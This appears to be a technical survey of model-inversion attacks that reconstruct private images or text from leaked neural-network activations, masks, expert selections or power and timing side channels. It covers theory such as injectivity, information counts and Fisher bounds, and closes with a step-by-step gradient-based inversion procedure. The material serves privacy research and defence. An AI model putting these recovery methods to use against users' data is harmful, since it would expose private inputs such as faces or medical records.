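# Reconstructing private inputs from partial or noisy neural network activations

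## Leaked activations and the reconstruction problem

A neural network computes many intermediate values from an input before it produces an output. An observer who obtains information about these values can try to reconstruct the private input, such as a user's photograph or sentence, which is called inversion. The observer may be a server operator who receives the values by design, or someone with a sensor on the same chip who measures only how much current the calculation draws. The signal is often incomplete or noisy, so the seriousness of a leak depends on how much of the input the observer can still recover.

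### From a picture or a sentence to activations

The image classifier VGG-16 takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies some of its incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a sum z, and applies a simple function to z. The result is the unit's activation. All the activations of one layer together are its intermediate features.

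VGG-16 begins with convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a 3 by 3 patch and the same set of weights slides across the whole picture. Each set of weights produces one grid of activations, called a feature map. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) gives a VGG-16 architecture whose first layer has 64 sets of weights, producing 64 feature maps with about 3.2 million activations, 21 times as many numbers as the picture. Pooling layers then halve the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, while later convolutions add more maps. After five poolings, 512 maps of 7 by 7 remain (25,088 numbers). The last three layers reduce these to 4,096, again 4,096, and finally 1,000 scores, one per category. Early features therefore keep the picture's spatial layout in fine detail, while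 late ones are few and tied to the category.

The simple function in most image networks is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a unit with no bias might have nine weights, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark on the left (brightness 20) and bright on the right (200), its weighted sum z is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540, and so is its activation. For the mirrored patch, z is −540, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit is active where brightness rises from left to right and zero elsewhere, so even a record of only which units are active is a crude map of edges.

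Zeros are very common. *SkipLane* (2026), a chip design that skips zeros to save work, reports that they often make up 50–85% of a layer's activations in an image network. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of zeros during the training of a small language model with squared ReLU units. It rose from about 50%, roughly what random weights would give, to 82%. They measured 93% in the trained Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To save memory, they store the features as a mask, with one bit per unit to mark the active ones, and a list of magnitudes, the sizes of the nonzero activations. The mask and magnitudes together restore the features exactly, but an observer may get only one of them.

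Text takes a similar route. A language model cuts a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then has two parts. An attention block mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" stood earlier in the sentence, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. *Prox* (2026) gives the form of feed-forward block most widely used today, called SwiGLU:

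$$\text{FFN}(x) = (xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}))\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here x is the token's vector, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but its output only approaches zero for strongly negative sums. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of the values are exactly zero with ReLU and practically none are with SiLU. Many values in SiLU models are close to zero, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but turning them into a mask requires choosing a threshold.

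### How the numbers get out

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *side channel* as any way of inferring a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from indirect physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emission. These effects vary with a neural network's input because the chip processes different numbers for different inputs. Flipping bits inside a chip draws current, and a chip that skips zeros finishes sooner when there are more of them. A trace is a series of measurements that an observer records while the network runs. According to the survey of earlier attacks in *Guess My Weight* (2026), researchers have used timing to learn about a network's activation functions, and power and electromagnetic traces to learn about its inputs and layer types.

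Activations can also leak without a sensor. Some systems send intermediate features from a phone to a server, and others split a large model across machines with different owners, each of whom can read the activations that pass through their machine.

One equation covers all these cases:

$$y = O(f(x)) + \text{noise}$$

The observer receives y = O(f(x)) + ε, where x is the private input, f is the layers up to the point of the leak, O determines what the observer gets from the activations, and ε is noise. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) uses the same equation without the noise term, because the server in that study receives its data intact. Additive noise suits a continuous signal such as a voltage. In a signal made of discrete choices, noise means that some entries are wrong. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As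 Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) simulates this by replacing a fraction of the entries with random ones.

It is useful to distinguish O from the noise because repeated measurements can reduce only the noise. If the noise is independent between measurements, averaging n of them reduces its error by a factor of √n, which is why Etim and colleagues took about a million sensor samples per image. Recovering what O discards requires knowledge from another source.

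### What the observer receives

Suppose a layer had only six units, with activations (0, 3, 0, 7, 1, 0). The common observation models would hand over the following.

| Observation model | What the observer gets |
|---|---|
| All features | 0, 3, 0, 7, 1, 0 |
| Some features (here the two largest) | 3 at position 2, 7 at position 4 |
| Mask | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Magnitudes without positions | 1, 3 and 7, in no known order |
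| Sum over the units | 11 |
| Hamming weights | 0, 2, 0, 3, 1, 0 |
| Expert selections (if the six numbers were scores for six experts) | experts 2 and 4 |

In the phone-and-server arrangement just mentioned, the phone sends the server all the features, but it may instead send only some to save bandwidth. In the standard set-up of Hoefler and colleagues, a layer has 8,192 activations for a small photograph, and the phone sends the 409 largest with their positions. In another of their set-ups, the phone sends only the positions, which form a mask.

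A mask can also come from a physical measurement. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) reports that the ReLU routine on a common microcontroller takes more clock cycles for a negative sum than for a positive one, so the duration of each ReLU reveals one bit of the mask. The same chip stores a number as a mantissa, which is between 1 and 2, times a power of two, and the time for a multiplication depends only on the mantissas. This timing can therefore reveal something about a number's leading digits but not its scale. For example, 3, 6 and 12 all have the mantissa 1.5, so the timing can't distinguish them.

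Sums arise because hardware does many things at once. When a chip processes the red, green and blue values of a pixel in parallel, the sensor used by Etim and colleagues registers their combined power consumption, so the observer can directly recover a greyscale image at best. A chip that processes the colours one after another gives three separate traces. This experiment leaks the pixels themselves as the first layer multiplies them, so f is the identity here. In *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026), the observer gets a far coarser sum, a single number per query, which is the time a zero-skipping processor needs for the whole calculation. Patient records with one surgical procedure code produced 4% more zeros than records with another, and ran faster.

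The Hamming weight of a binary number is the count of its 1s. For an 8-bit pixel value v with bits v₀ to v₇,

$$HW(v) = \sum_{i=0}^{7} v_i$$

The Hamming weight of a pixel's brightness, which is the number of 1s in its binary form, is a poor guide to how the pixel looks. Brightness 127 is 01111111 in binary and has weight 7, while 128 is 10000000 and has weight 1, though the eye cannot tell the two greys apart. Conversely, 70 of the 256 possible brightness values have weight 4. Power draw still tends to follow the Hamming weight, because more 1s cause more switching in a multiplication. Etim and colleagues treat the Hamming weight as the physically grounded model of their leak, and the assumption that power follows brightness itself as a best case for the attacker.

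Expert selections come from mixture-of-experts language models, in which the feed-forward block consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 in each of 24 layers. In Nuriyev and Kulp's setting, the observer gets only these unordered sets of four, without the router's scores or any activation. Theory is needed to establish how much of an input each of these signals can determine. The toy table is a poor guide to this because the shorter rows are not always harmless.

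### What the observer knows beforehand

Most of these signals can't be interpreted on their own. The observer needs to know the network's architecture to tell which unit each number belongs to. For physical traces, the observer also needs the circuit's schedule to match a dip in voltage to a pixel. Etim and colleagues assume the observer knows both and can tell when the first layer starts.

A white-box observer has the network's weights as well as the leaked activations. They can start from a random picture, compute the activations it would produce, and alter the picture step by step until its activations match the leaked ones. This method, matching by optimisation, uses the weights to calculate in which direction to change each pixel. A black-box observer can only run the network on chosen inputs, so they can't make that calculation, but they can still search for a matching picture. *Revisiting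 the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm that uses only trial evaluations.

An observer can also run a copy to collect pairs of inputs and signals. With enough pairs, the observer can train a second network, called a learned decoder, to reconstruct inputs directly from signals. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, needed about 4,000 pairs to do this for ordinary photographs, with no knowledge of the victim's weights or architecture. The observer doesn't need a copy if pairs are available elsewhere, for example in a company's internal logs, a source that Nuriyev and Kulp list. In *PowerGAN* (2023), a decoder produced brain scans from the power consumption of an accelerator chip without prior knowledge of the network on it.

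The images or texts in such pairs are auxiliary data, meaning inputs similar to the victim's that the observer already holds. They also shape the prior, which is what the observer assumes about likely inputs before any leak. A prior can be as simple as the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, or as detailed as an image generator trained on thousands of faces. Auxiliary data can decide whether an attack succeeds. Hoefler and colleagues gave the same masks to two attackers. One had the weights but no data and recovered almost nothing, while the other had similar images and a learned decoder and recovered recognisable pictures. A report that an attack failed is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists what the attacker had.

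### Four goals and how to score them

An observer may want the exact input, a likeness of it, the identity of a person in it, or its class. Exactness matters most for text, where a password with one wrong character will not work. For photographs, people usually accept a likeness that a human can make sense of. A sharper reconstruction of a face does not always identify the person better, since a blurred one may be enough to pick them out of a list and a sharp one may look like somebody else.

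The class can be the most damaging of the four, although it sounds the least serious. Asher and colleagues identify the correct one of ten surgical procedures in 70% of cases on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with about 10% by guessing. They use the response time, the label the system returns and the fields that are not secret, and do not try to reconstruct the medical record.

Reconstructions are scored in several ways because success at one goal is weak evidence of success at another. Ren and colleagues inverted features of the image classifier AlexNet with two versions of their method. The pixel errors were almost the same (20.5 and 20.6 decibels on the scale below), but an independent classifier correctly classified the object in 5.7% of the reconstructions from the first version and 28.8% from the second.

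PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel error in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. If every pixel is off by 10 levels, MSE is 100 and PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025/100), or 28.1 decibels. Halving the error in every pixel adds about 6 decibels.

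SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images through a small window that moves across both. In the definition that Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, set out, the score for one window is

$$\frac{2pq + c}{p^2 + q^2 + c} \cdot \frac{2u + k}{s^2 + t^2 + k}$$

where p and q are the average brightness of the two images inside the window, s and t their standard deviations (a measure of contrast), u the covariance, which is high when both images get lighter and darker in the same places, and c and k small constants for numerical stability. The average over all windows is the SSIM. It equals 1 only for identical images and very rarely a window comes out negative. Zero is not the right baseline, however. On one standard set of small photographs, Hoefler and colleagues got 0.145 by submitting the average picture every time, with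 no leak whatever.

Rank-1 re-identification is the share of reconstructions that a face recognition program matches most closely to the right person in a gallery of known faces. Rank-5 is the share for which the right person is among the five closest matches. Hoefler and colleagues use a gallery of 211 people with one photograph each, so random guessing would give a rank-1 score of 1/211, or 0.47%. Reports of these scores need to include the gallery size, because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which rank-1 performance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size.

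Token accuracy is the corresponding score for text. It is the share of positions at which the decoder's first guess is exactly the right token, so a synonym counts as wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp reach 91.2% on passages of 32 tokens, or about three wrong tokens per passage. When the target is a class, the score is plain accuracy. Separate experiments address the disputed question of whether any of these scores tracks what a person would count as a breach of privacy.

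### Why so much of the evidence comes from split inference

Split inference, also called collaborative inference, runs the first layers of a network on the user's device, which sends the intermediate features f(x) to a server that runs the remaining layers. This spares a weak device most of the computation, and proponents have often presented it as good for privacy because the raw input never leaves the device. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) credits He and colleagues with the first attack on that claim, in 2019.

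This arrangement is convenient for researchers because they can run the first layers in software and record every activation exactly, for as many inputs as they like, without an oscilloscope. Such an experiment matches, or nearly matches, the real situation when the threat is a curious server. For a power or timing leak, it shows what the same inversion method would recover from perfect measurements at that layer, and real measurements would yield less. Nuriyev and Kulp divide the problem in the same way for text, assuming the observer already has the expert selections and studying only how to reconstruct the words from them.

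A real tap can yield much worse data than a perfect one. To get usable traces, Etim and colleagues reduced the victim to a single first-layer filter, slowed its clock to 25 MHz and amplified its signal. But a poor reconstruction from clean features does not show that the leak is harmless, because a better decoder may recover more from the same features.

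## Theory: what a leaked signal can determine

How well an observer can reconstruct an input depends on three properties of the leaked signal. Uniqueness means only one input fits the signal. Stability means a little noise in the signal causes only a little error in the reconstruction. Computability means the observer can find the input in a realistic amount of time.

Uniqueness does not guarantee the other two. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, and a sensor measures the first pixel plus a thousandth of the second. A reading of 3.001 fits only the picture (3, 1). But noise of 0.1 hardly matters for the first pixel and leaves the second almost unknown.

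### One input and three units

A layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might have three units without biases that apply ReLU to x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The input (3, 1) then produces the activations 3, 1 and 2. An observer who sees all three activations knows the input, because the first two are x₁ and x₂.

The mask shows only that all three units are active, so x₁ and x₂ are both positive and x₁ is larger than x₂. The inputs that fit form a wedge between the positive x₁-axis and the line x₁ = x₂. This wedge contains (3, 1), but also (300, 100) and (3, 2.9).

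Now suppose the observer has the mask and the sum of the activations, which is 6. When all three units are active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. This fixes x₁ at 3, but x₂ cancels out and could be anything between 0 and 3. Without the mask, the sum would be even more ambiguous. For example, the input (−1, 6) has the activations 0, 6 and 0, which also add to 6.

The same geometry holds in larger networks. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the inputs with the same mask across all layers form a convex region with flat sides, and that the network is linear inside it. Each bit of the mask gives the observer a linear inequality, and each known magnitude gives a linear equation. Only six of the eight combinations of bits can occur for the three units above, because x₁ − x₂ must be positive when x₁ is positive and x₂ is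 negative, and negative when those signs are reversed. An example network in their paper has six hidden units and 22 regions, although six bits have 64 combinations.

A region can be small enough to contain only one known picture. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, a 2021 empirical study, reports that in well-trained networks the overwhelming majority of regions contain at most one training example. An observer with a list of candidate photographs could then use the full mask to pick out the right one, even though many slightly different pictures would produce the same mask.

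### When a ReLU layer is invertible

A layer is injective if different inputs always produce different activations. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) shows that a ReLU layer is injective exactly when, for every input, the active units supply enough independent equations to solve for all of the input's coordinates. The three-unit layer has enough equations at (3, 1) but not at (−1, 1), where only the x₂ unit is active. Both (−1, 1) and (−5, 1) produce the activations 0, 1 and 0.

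An injective ReLU layer needs at least twice as many units as inputs. Without biases, reversing the sign of an input switches the active units off and the inactive ones on, so each set must be large enough to determine the input on its own. Twice as many can be enough. With two inputs, four units that apply ReLU to x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ let both inputs be recovered, because one unit in each pair keeps what ReLU removes from the other. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that trained image networks tend to have filters in such opposite pairs.

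Layers with random weights need more units per input to be injective. For large layers with independent Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues prove that injectivity almost certainly fails at 3.3 units per input or fewer and almost certainly holds at 10.5 or more. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, cite an improved upper figure of 9.091 and disprove a conjecture that the exact threshold is about 8.34. They also explain why two units per input are not enough. With n input values, some input vector will usually switch off almost 2n of the random units at once, and at least n others must still be active. Depth seems to help, since Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculates that the expansion needed falls rapidly with each further layer.

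These thresholds cover the worst possible input, but a victim's photograph is just one input. Puthawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 2.1 random units per input number were enough to invert a layer at one fixed point, where about half the units are active. That figure is more relevant to a leak than 9 or 10. The first layer of VGG-16 has 21 activations per input number, far above any of these thresholds. Its last pooled features have only one for every six input numbers, too few to be injective on all real-valued inputs. They could still separate all actual photographs, which consist of whole numbers and follow strong regularities, but the separation may be as fragile as that between the two pixels in the 3.001 example.

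Trained weights are not independent Gaussian numbers, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to real networks. Checking whether a particular layer is injective is also hard. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. The paper's algorithm may have to search (d + 1)ᵈ branches for d inputs, which is about 10³⁹ for a 3 by 3 colour patch with 27 inputs.

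### Recovery from signs alone

Each bit in a ReLU mask is the sign of a weighted sum. One-bit compressed sensing studies how to recover a signal from such bits, and Hoefler and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Boufounos and Baraniuk as a precedent for their work on masks. Ordinary compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has unknowns by assuming some structure, typically that most of the signal's entries are zero in a suitable representation. The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each measurement.

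Additional signs narrow the wedge in the example. A unit that computes x₁ − 2x₂ would be active at (3, 1), and one that computes x₁ − 4x₂ would not, so x₁ must be between two and four times x₂. More units of this kind could determine the ratio to any precision, but not the scale, because (3, 1) and (300, 100) give the same sign in every unit without a bias. Units with biases can also limit the scale. If a unit that computes x₁ − 2.5 is active and one that computes x₁ − 3.5 is not, then x₁ is between 2.5 and 3.5, and the bounds on the ratio imply that x₂ is between about 0.6 and 1.75.

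The masks in Hoefler and colleagues' main experiments mark only the largest activations, so they show how units compare with each other, not the sign of each activation. Each of the 409 marked activations is at least as large as each of the 7,783 unmarked ones, which gives about 3.2 million comparisons. Most of these are redundant, as a count of the possible masks shows.

### Counting bits

A signal with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. If identifying the input takes more bits than that, some inputs must produce the same signal, and no decoder can tell them apart from the signal alone.

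| Signal | Bits it can carry | Bits needed for the exact input |
|---|---|---|
| Mask of the 409 largest among 8,192 activations | at most about 2,340 | 98,304 for a raw 64 by 64 colour picture |
| Hamming weight of a uniformly random byte | about 2.54 on average | 8 |
| Expert selections for one token: 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers | at most 363 | about 17.6 to name one of 201,088 tokens |

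The figure for the mask is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 409 positions from 8,192, and it is 2.4% of the raw picture's size. Raw size overstates the number of bits needed to specify a photograph, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. But even if a photograph needed only a tenth of the raw size, about 9,800 bits, the mask would provide only about a quarter of that, so an exact reconstruction of the pixels is implausible.

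Some Hamming weights reveal more about a byte than others. A weight of 0 identifies the byte, while the middle weights leave dozens of candidates. On average, about 5.5 bits remain unknown, equivalent to a choice among 44 equally likely values. An observer would have to use neighbouring pixels to narrow down the candidates.

For text, by contrast, the leaked expert selections can carry more information than is needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so each layer can carry up to 15.1 bits and 24 layers up to 363. In practice, some sets of experts occur more often than others, which lowers the total. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated each layer's entropy from these frequencies, and the estimates add up to 206 bits. This is still an overestimate because selections in different layers are correlated, but it is more than ten times the number of bits needed to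 identify a token. Tokens also come from a finite list, so an imprecise estimate can still lead to exactly the right token, whereas a slightly wrong pixel can't be corrected this way.

Goals short of reconstructing the picture need far fewer bits. Picking one person out of a gallery of 211 takes 7.7 bits, and picking one out of eight billion takes about 33. A 2,340-bit mask has more than enough capacity for either, though not enough for the picture.

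However, available bits aren't always useful. Nuriyev and Kulp warn against reading their total as "bits of token identity" because expert selections also depend on the surrounding text. In Hoefler and colleagues' work, the 409 activations marked by the mask take up 6,544 bits at 16 bits each, almost three times as many as the mask itself. Yet without their positions, these values produced nothing better than an average picture. Useful bits can also be inaccessible, as when a photograph is encrypted. It retains all of its information, but an observer can't use any of it without the key.

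### What a generative prior adds

If the observer knows that x₂ is always a third of x₁, every possible input has the form (3t, t), where only t is unknown. The mask and the sum of 6, which previously did not determine x₂, now determine the input exactly. If the assumption is wrong and the true input is (3, 2), the signal is the same, so the observer still arrives at (3, 1) and cannot detect the mistake from the signal.

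An image generator can also reduce the number of measurements an observer needs. It turns a short list of k numbers, the latent code, into a picture with many more values, so the observer only has to find the code. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) proves that on the order of k log L random Gaussian measurements are enough to recover a signal that lies near the generator's outputs, where L limits how much the output can change for a given change in the code. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 5 to 10 times fewer measurements than Lasso, a standard method that relies on sparsity, for the same accuracy.

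Recovery can also work from only the signs of the measurements. In *Robust One-Bit Recovery via ReLU Generative Networks*, Qiu, Wei and Yang (2019) prove that, for a ReLU generator with k inputs, n layers and d output values, roughly kn log d/ε² noisy one-bit measurements are enough to recover the output to within an error of ε. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many bits. For generators with few layers, no method could succeed with far fewer measurements.

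The guarantees come with conditions that a leak from a trained network rarely meets:

- The measurements are random and linear, and nobody chose them with the signal in mind. *A unified framework for learning with nonlinear model classes* (2023) extends the guarantee to much more general linear measurements, but a leak from a deep layer is not linear in the picture.
- The signal lies close to something the generator can produce. A person with an unusual scar may not.
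- The observer finds the code that fits best, or nearly so, which can be a hard search in itself.

Some error can remain even when all of this holds. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) notes that a small additive error is unavoidable for generators in general, unlike in classical sparse recovery.

Gilbert and colleagues apply compressed sensing to the network itself. They assume that a layer's filters are random and that an image is a combination of a few of them. The reconstruction error then has an upper limit that depends on a distortion factor δ, which measures how far the filters are from preserving the length of such combinations. The limit is about 5% of the input's length for δ = 0.01 and 61% for δ = 0.1. The theorem's requirements on the layer, such as its number of channels, scale with 1/δ², so they are a hundred times greater for the 5% limit than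 for the 61% limit. This result helps explain why image networks are approximately invertible, but it does not measure how much a particular trained network leaks.

### Noise and Fisher information

Now give the observer all three activations of the example again, but with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each. Fisher information measures how strongly a signal responds to a small change in the input, relative to the noise. If x₁ rises slightly, the reading of the x₁ unit rises by the same amount, which amounts to a Fisher information of 1/s² about x₁. Halving the noise quadruples it. The x₁ − x₂ unit adds another 1/s² about each coordinate, but it responds identically to a rise in x₁ and an equal fall in x₂. A matrix combines these contributions:

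$$I = \frac{1}{s^2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I^{-1} = \frac{s^2}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each 2 on the diagonal of I is the number of units that respond to that coordinate, and the −1s arise because the x₁ − x₂ unit mixes the two coordinates. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the diagonal of the inverse of I gives the smallest variance possible for an unbiased estimate, which is one whose errors average to zero for every input. Here the variance is at least 2s²/3, so the typical error in each coordinate is at least 0.82s. Without the x₁ − x₂ unit, the minimum would be s, so this redundant unit helps the observer whenever there is noise.

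For a whole network, the matrix is JᵀJ/s², where J lists how much each activation changes per unit of change in each input. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the matrix by the average of its diagonal, which is 2/s² in the example. The reciprocal of this average is a lower bound on the mean squared error of unbiased estimates. It gives a typical error of at least 0.71s, which is correct but weaker than 0.82s. The average does not reflect that the leak is three times as informative when x₁ and x₂ move in opposite directions as when they move together. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) inverts the matrix before averaging, which recovers the 0.82s.

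Fisher information also shows how a layer can be injective but unstable. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small factor, say 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Without noise, these sums can be recovered exactly, but undoing the multiplication magnifies any noise by a factor of 100. For injective layers with ordinary ReLU, Puthawala and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on such magnification, but it loosens as the number of units grows. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) proves a limit that does not loosen with the number of units.

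### Bounds for observers with a prior

The Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimates does not apply to most real attacks, because an observer with a prior makes biased estimates. Suppose inputs scatter around a known average of (3, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, and the noise s is 0.4. The bound is then 0.33, but an observer who ignores the leak and always answers (3, 1) has a typical error of 0.2. The error can be below the bound because this answer is biased for every input except (3, 1).

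Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which covers every estimate:

$$\text{average squared error per coordinate} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{F + P}$$

F is the average Fisher information per coordinate in the leak, and P is the information in the prior, which is large when likely inputs are close together. In the example, F is 12.5 and P is 25, so no observer can have a typical error below 0.16. Hwang and colleagues' version of the bound raises this limit to 0.17. The leak can therefore reduce the error of a blind guess by less than a fifth.

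Nobody knows the prior P for photographs, so researchers have to estimate it from data. Maeng and colleagues did so for handwritten digits and small photographs, adding noise to the pictures because the mathematics requires it. Their bound held against every attack they tried until they added 25 times less noise to the photographs, when an attack beat the estimated bound. They suspect that their estimate of the prior had failed. This kind of bound is also an average over all inputs, so an attack may reconstruct some pictures much better than the bound suggests.

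Many leaks in split inference have no noise, which makes F infinite and the bound zero. Even so, the signal may not fully determine the input. For example, given the mask and the exact sum of 6, an observer who considers every x₂ between 0 and 3 equally likely can do no better than guess 1.5, with a typical error of 0.87. Hwang and colleagues derive a bound for such cases from the directions to which a network is insensitive for every input. This bound is zero if the network is sensitive to each direction for at least some inputs. It is therefore zero for the three-unit layer over inputs of both signs, although the layer loses x₁ completely at (−1, 1).

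No attack in Hwang and colleagues' tests beat their bounds. The bounds were fairly tight for linear and early layers but loose for later layers with trained weights. Hwang and colleagues say the mathematics may not account for all the difficulty that depth adds, or the attacks may have been too weak. Their tests on linear layers also show that a prior matters most when the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. A learned decoder worked better in that case, while matching by optimisation worked better when the layer had more outputs than inputs.

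Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, start from conditional entropy instead, the uncertainty H(x|z) that remains about the input x once the observer has the features z. For an input with d values, they prove that

$$\text{average squared error per coordinate} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2H(x|z)/d}$$

For x₂ in the case just described, H is ln 3, and the formula gives a typical error of at least 0.73. The true error is 0.87. For x₁ and x₂ together, the formula gives zero, because x₁ is known exactly and the entropy is therefore minus infinity. A low value is therefore weak evidence that the whole input is exposed.

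To compute H for a real network, Xia and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the features and model the features as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The result still includes the entropy of the photographs themselves, which is unknown. Training a defence is unaffected because this entropy is constant, and adding the measure to existing defences improved their resistance to inversion by averages of 12.9% to 48.2%. The unknown entropy is still a problem for anyone who wants to certify a minimum error in a deployed system.

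### Finding the input

If the observer knows the mask of every layer, inverting a ReLU network only requires solving linear equations, as *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) points out. Masks therefore make inversion easier to compute, in addition to the information they carry. An observer who has only the output of a deep layer must work out which hidden units were active, and M hidden units have up to 2ᴹ combinations. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, give a method that finds every input that produces a given output, but conclude that its exponential running time makes it impractical for large networks.

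A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. The 2019 paper proves that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete for a four-layer ReLU network. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that exact inversion takes time exponential in the length of the latent code, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles holds. But these proofs use artificial networks that encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to invert.

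*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) describes a class of networks that a layer-by-layer method can provably invert, without assuming random weights. One condition is that each layer has more nonzero activations than the previous layer has units. The first layer of VGG-16 would satisfy this even if 85% of its activations were zero, since about 480,000 nonzero activations would remain for 150,528 inputs. Later layers can't satisfy it because they shrink.

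In practice, observers settle for an approximate answer. Searching for a matching image by optimisation can stall at one that fits the signal poorly, even when a better one exists. A learned decoder avoids the search, but it returns a typical input for that kind of signal, and that input may not reproduce the signal when run through the network.

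## Experiments with intact image features: matching and learned decoders

Researchers developed the two basic inversion methods between 2014 and 2016 to learn what information about a photograph survives in each layer of an image classifier, not to study privacy. They used every activation of a layer at full precision, so the results are a best case for each method and don't show that a real channel would deliver such features. Each experiment inverts only one layer, so the results also don't limit what several layers could reveal together.

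### Matching by optimisation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for a picture whose activations match the leaked ones. If y stands for the leaked activations, f for the layers that produced them and x̂ for the candidate picture, the search minimises

$$\frac{\|f(\hat{x}) - y\|^2}{\|y\|^2} + a\,A(\hat{x}) + b\,V(\hat{x})$$

The fraction is the feature mismatch, meaning the squared distance between the candidate's activations and the leaked ones, relative to the squared size of the leaked ones. The other terms penalise pictures that don't look like photographs, and the constants a and b set the strength of the penalty. A is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values (measured from the average), so it becomes enormous when pixels leave the normal range. V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring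 pixels:

$$V(\hat{x}) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (\hat{x}_{i,j+1} - \hat{x}_{i,j})^2 + (\hat{x}_{i+1,j} - \hat{x}_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

With β = 1, the penalty is 30 for a speckled row of pixels such as 0, 10, 0, 10, but only 10 for a clean edge (0, 0, 10, 10) or a gradual slope (0, 3, 7, 10). This discourages speckle without discouraging edges, but it left isolated spikes in reconstructions from layers that skip or pool positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi removed the spikes by raising β to 2, which squares the differences between neighboring pixels. The penalty is then 100 for the edge and 34 for the slope, so edges are blurred.

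The search uses gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but it changes the picture and leaves the weights alone:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Run the candidate through the layers and add up the mismatch and the penalty.
3. Work backwards through the layers to calculate how this total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This step requires the weights.
4. Shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total, and add nine tenths of the previous shift to keep up momentum.
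5. Repeat from step 2 for a few hundred rounds, then continue with smaller shifts until the total stops falling.

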